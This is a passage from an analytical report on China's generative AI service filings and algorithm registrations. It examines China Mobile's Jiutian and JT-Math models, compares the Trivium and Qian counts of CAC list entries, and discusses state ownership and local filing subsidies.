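The Interim Measures don't mention open weights. Publishing a model's weights for developers is probably not a service to the public under the Measures, because whoever runs the model produces the content, so China Mobile could release JT-Math without a generative AI service filing. One could argue that the release is public in the ordinary sense, since anyone in China can download the model and generate text with it. The case for filing would be much clearer if China Mobile ran a website where visitors could try JT-Math.

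A company that downloads JT-Math and builds a public tutoring app would have its own duties. It could use the lighter registration route only if running a downloaded copy counts as calling the model directly. Qian treats installing an unmodified model on a company's own servers as deployment, like calling it through an API, but treats fine-tuning as new development. On that reading, the tutoring company could use the registration route with an unmodified copy but would need a full filing if it fine-tuned the model. Registration would also require JT-Math itself to count as a filed model. An entry for a Jiutian chatbot may not be enough, since JT-Math is a separate model with its own name and training.

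### The new Jiutian company

China Mobile inaugurated a separate company, China Mobile Jiutian Artificial Intelligence Technology Co Ltd, in July 2025. If the dual filing dates from 2024, the new company is very unlikely to have made it. China Daily doesn't report whether the company took over any existing services or filings.

If the new company did take over a public chatbot, the provider's name in the algorithm filing would change, and China Mobile would have to report the change. The rules do not specify whether a generative AI service filing can move to another company in the same group or whether the new operator must apply for a new one. Alternatively, the research institute, or whichever China Mobile company filed the model, could keep the filing while the new company runs an app that calls the model. The new company could then register the app but would still need its own algorithm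 filing, like a provincial subsidiary whose app calls Jiutian.

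## What the full public lists show about state-owned companies

One study counted about 41 China Mobile entries in the CAC's public lists by April 2025, more than for Baidu or ByteDance. A later study found only three, but the two studies used different lists and counted different things, so neither number alone shows how much AI China Mobile has built. Together, they give a rough idea of where the company stands among state-owned developers.

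### How fast the lists have grown

The CAC had completed filings for 64 generative AI services by December 2023, two months after Jiutian's launch. The number reached 188 in August 2024 and 302 that December, according to a CAC report that Cui Jia (2025) covered in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* adds 105 registrations, which the CAC counts separately. The later figures in the table come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by June 30* (2026) and the CAC's notice of November 2026.

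| End of | Generative AI service filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not reported |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 20 service filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations have recently grown even faster. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, while the CAC completed 133 service filings.

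These totals are cumulative. The new filings that the CAC announced every two months in 2026 add up to 497, exactly the increase in its total since the end of 2025, so the CAC did not subtract services that had closed. The number of services still running is probably lower than 1,245.

The lists of algorithm filings are much longer. Pi and colleagues found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, and 76% of those organisations had only one entry.

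### Forty-one entries or three

Trivium China combined 3,739 records up to April 2025. Of these, 3,234 came from the deep synthesis lists, and Trivium labelled the other 505 as generative AI services. It matched subsidiaries to well-known parent companies and attributed 41 records to China Mobile, 38 to China Telecom and six to China Unicom.

Trivium gives the three operators' combined total as 75, but these figures add up to 85. If 75 is correct, at least one count is too high, and China Mobile might have only 31 entries, fewer than China Telecom.

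The 505 generative AI records also seem to mix filings with registrations. MLex (2025) reported 439 filings and 233 registrations by the end of June 2025, including 93 filings and 74 registrations added since the start of April. The totals at the end of March were therefore 346 filings and 159 registrations, which add up to 505. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) confirms the number of filings. Some of the entries that Trivium attributes to China Mobile could therefore be registrations of apps that call an already filed model, possibly another company's.

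In an analysis of more than 6,000 records, Qian uses the generative AI service lists to identify who has developed or deployed a model, and the deep synthesis lists mainly to study what leading AI developers are building. The three models attributed to China Mobile come from the service lists, so that count of three excludes most of the entries that Trivium counted.

| Company | Trivium: all records, April 2025 | Qian: models in the service records, November 2025 |
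|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 41 | 3 |
| China Telecom | 38 | 5 |
| Inspur | 28 | 7 |
| China Unicom | 6 | Not given |

China Mobile ranks first in Trivium's count, but in Qian's count Inspur, an IT group, ranks first and China Mobile ranks below China Telecom. The most likely explanation is that China Mobile has put many separate generative tools on the market but filed few models.

The number of entries for DeepSeek depends on which kind is counted. Pi and colleagues found two algorithm entries for the company, and Qian found one in the service records. Trivium counted both kinds and got three. A Jiutian chatbot with both kinds of entry would appear twice in Trivium's total, although users would see one product.

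Both studies find that private companies account for most of China's generative AI filings and that the big telecom operators are among the most active state-owned developers. But Qian's service data is partly based on Trivium's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two datasets were independent.

### Which companies count as state-owned

Trivium linked about 834 of its records, or 22%, to the state. It searched state databases in batches and checked only a sample of the results, and it warns of errors. Its very broad definition covers research institutes, university companies, state media affiliates, companies that SASAC or its local counterparts own, and private companies in which a state fund holds some shares. A start-up with one small state-backed investor could therefore count. Trivium does not count Huawei or ByteDance, though it expects some readers to object.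 The share of entries from state-controlled companies must be lower than the share with any state tie.

Qian gives no overall percentage and no formal test of state ownership. Qian discusses state-owned enterprises, universities, public laboratories, government bodies and state media, and includes an AI agent from Great Wall Motors, in which the state holds only about 8%. Qian also classes Inspur as a state-owned enterprise alongside the telecom operators, whereas Trivium lists it among technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

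China Mobile counts as state-owned under any of these definitions. Its 41 entries are about 5% of those that Trivium links to the state, and would make up a larger share under a narrower definition.

Trivium also concludes that China Mobile "appears to be among the only" central state-owned enterprises doing innovative work on generative AI. It bases this judgement on signs that other state-owned companies relied on outside help for several of their large models, not on the number of entries. State media reported that China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek had helped PetroChina develop its Kunlun model. The dairy company Mengniu said it had built MengniuGPT with technology partners, and State Grid planned to improve its Guangming model by training it on DeepSeek's output.

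That is reasonable evidence that the other companies did not work alone, but much weaker evidence about China Mobile. Trivium did not test Jiutian or compare its performance with that of other models. It also calls all three telecom operators the most innovative developers among central state-owned enterprises, but does not explain why China Telecom, which has almost as many entries as China Mobile, does not share China Mobile's distinction.

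### China Mobile's entries other than Jiutian

Besides Jiutian, the entries that Trivium attributes to China Mobile include code generators, chatbots, ringtone generators, text-to-speech tools, voiceprint recognition, assistants for homes and cars, emergency response tools, and medical emergency systems.

Trivium writes that China Mobile based these tools on models it had developed itself, but doesn't name the models. Some of the tools may run on Jiutian. A car assistant built on a Jiutian model, for example, could still need its own algorithm filing, so the number of entries without "Jiutian" in their name may overstate how many products work without it.

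Health care is one of the most crowded fields in the lists. Trivium counted 203 health entries. It used DeepSeek's model to assign each record to one sector, then reviewed a sample of 500. China Mobile, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Inspur are among the companies with health entries. Trivium doesn't describe what China Mobile's medical emergency systems generate, or whether patients, ambulance crews or call handlers use them. It also doesn't mention the question-answering system built on Jiutian for Peking Union Medical College Hospital.

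If a hospital opened such a system to patients, the entry might be in the hospital's name, and a search for China Mobile's own filings would miss it. The same search would miss PetroChina's Kunlun. Qian counts five AI medical assistants that public hospitals have deployed but doesn't identify the models behind them.

China Mobile's entries probably belong to several companies in the group. Pi and colleagues counted entries by individual company, and their top five were Tencent (33), ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing (14). No China Mobile company is among them, so each probably had 14 entries or fewer. If Trivium's count of 41 is right, at least three companies must have shared those entries.

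Alibaba shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Trivium credits it with 66 entries, the most of any group, yet no Alibaba company is in Pi and colleagues' top five. Alibaba's entries come from its logistics, shopping, food delivery and office software businesses, among others. Trivium's article does not break down China Mobile's entries this way, but anyone could use its spreadsheet to separate the research institute's filings from those of provincial and specialised subsidiaries.

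### Why more entries do not mean better or safer AI

China Mobile had almost 14 times as many entries in Trivium's data as DeepSeek, which had three when its models were drawing worldwide attention. Trivium warns that a high count mostly reflects how many subsidiaries, apps and projects a company has.

Because the lists generally record a family of models only once, updates make the number of entries an even weaker measure of a company's ability. Officials had meant the deep synthesis filing to track updates, but Qian found that only a few developers filed again for them in 2022 and 2023. A company that greatly improves one model every few months may therefore have fewer entries than one that launches ten simple apps.

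In its November 2026 notice, the CAC reported one change to a service filing in the previous two months. It was probably Apple's, since Yicai ran a headline on 9 November that Apple Intelligence had completed a filing for tablets and laptops. This suggests that China Mobile could amend a Jiutian service filing for a new use. However, more than 1,000 services have been filed, and developers update their models far more often than these filings change.

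A company's absence from the lists is also hard to interpret, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. If China Unicom has no entry for a model, it may be waiting for a decision, may have withdrawn the model or may never have applied. Reviews take months, so even a complete list lags behind what companies have built.

The lists also leave out internal systems, military research, services offered only abroad and specialised tools for a single business customer. These gaps matter for China Mobile because it sells many of its models to industry. Haibi's count of more than 50 industry models and Qian's count of three could both be correct if most of those models serve closed groups or belong to a family that the CAC lists only once.

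Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the totals. Trivium suspects its data contains a few because of how the CAC records algorithms. The CAC publishes the algorithm lists as Word files with no search tool, so researchers have to download and combine them, which can introduce more errors. Neither Trivium nor Qian claims to have fully cleaned the data.

The counts are also a poor measure of safety. Without published test results, outsiders can't tell whether China Telecom's five models did better than China Mobile's three, or whether any of them barely passed. Most of China Mobile's 41 entries are probably algorithm filings, which are weak evidence that officials tested the products.

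### Subsidies for filing

Local governments have given companies a financial reason to add entries. Besides the payments in Beijing and Hangzhou, Qian found one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing in dozens of cities. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Paying per algorithm could encourage a company to file several narrow tools separately when one broader filing might have been enough.

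Officials also use the filing counts to advertise their cities. The Beijing Municipal Government announced in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. Qian warns that some companies may have chosen their location for its subsidies, and so advises against using the counts to measure innovation.

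Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu accounted for nearly 80% of Trivium's records, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. These places have generous local governments, but they also have most of the leading AI companies and much of the country's technical talent, so companies would probably have filed many of the same products there without a reward.

Neither Qian nor Pi and colleagues report that China Mobile received a payment or made a filing because of one. A payment of 5 million yuan would be only about 0.001% of the group's revenue in the first half of 2026, but it could matter more to a small subsidiary or a project team with its own budget.

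Political pressure may be a stronger motive for a central state-owned enterprise. Trivium notes that in February 2025 Premier Li Qiang urged such companies to spend more on AI and experiment with generative models. His call could help explain later filings, but not a dual filing for Jiutian in 2024.

Trivium's spreadsheet would allow a rough test of whether subsidies mattered. Its approval dates and algorithm numbers indicate when and in which district a company filed. If several China Mobile companies filed in one district soon after it introduced a subsidy, while their counterparts elsewhere filed no similar products, the subsidy would be a plausible cause, but neither study makes this comparison.
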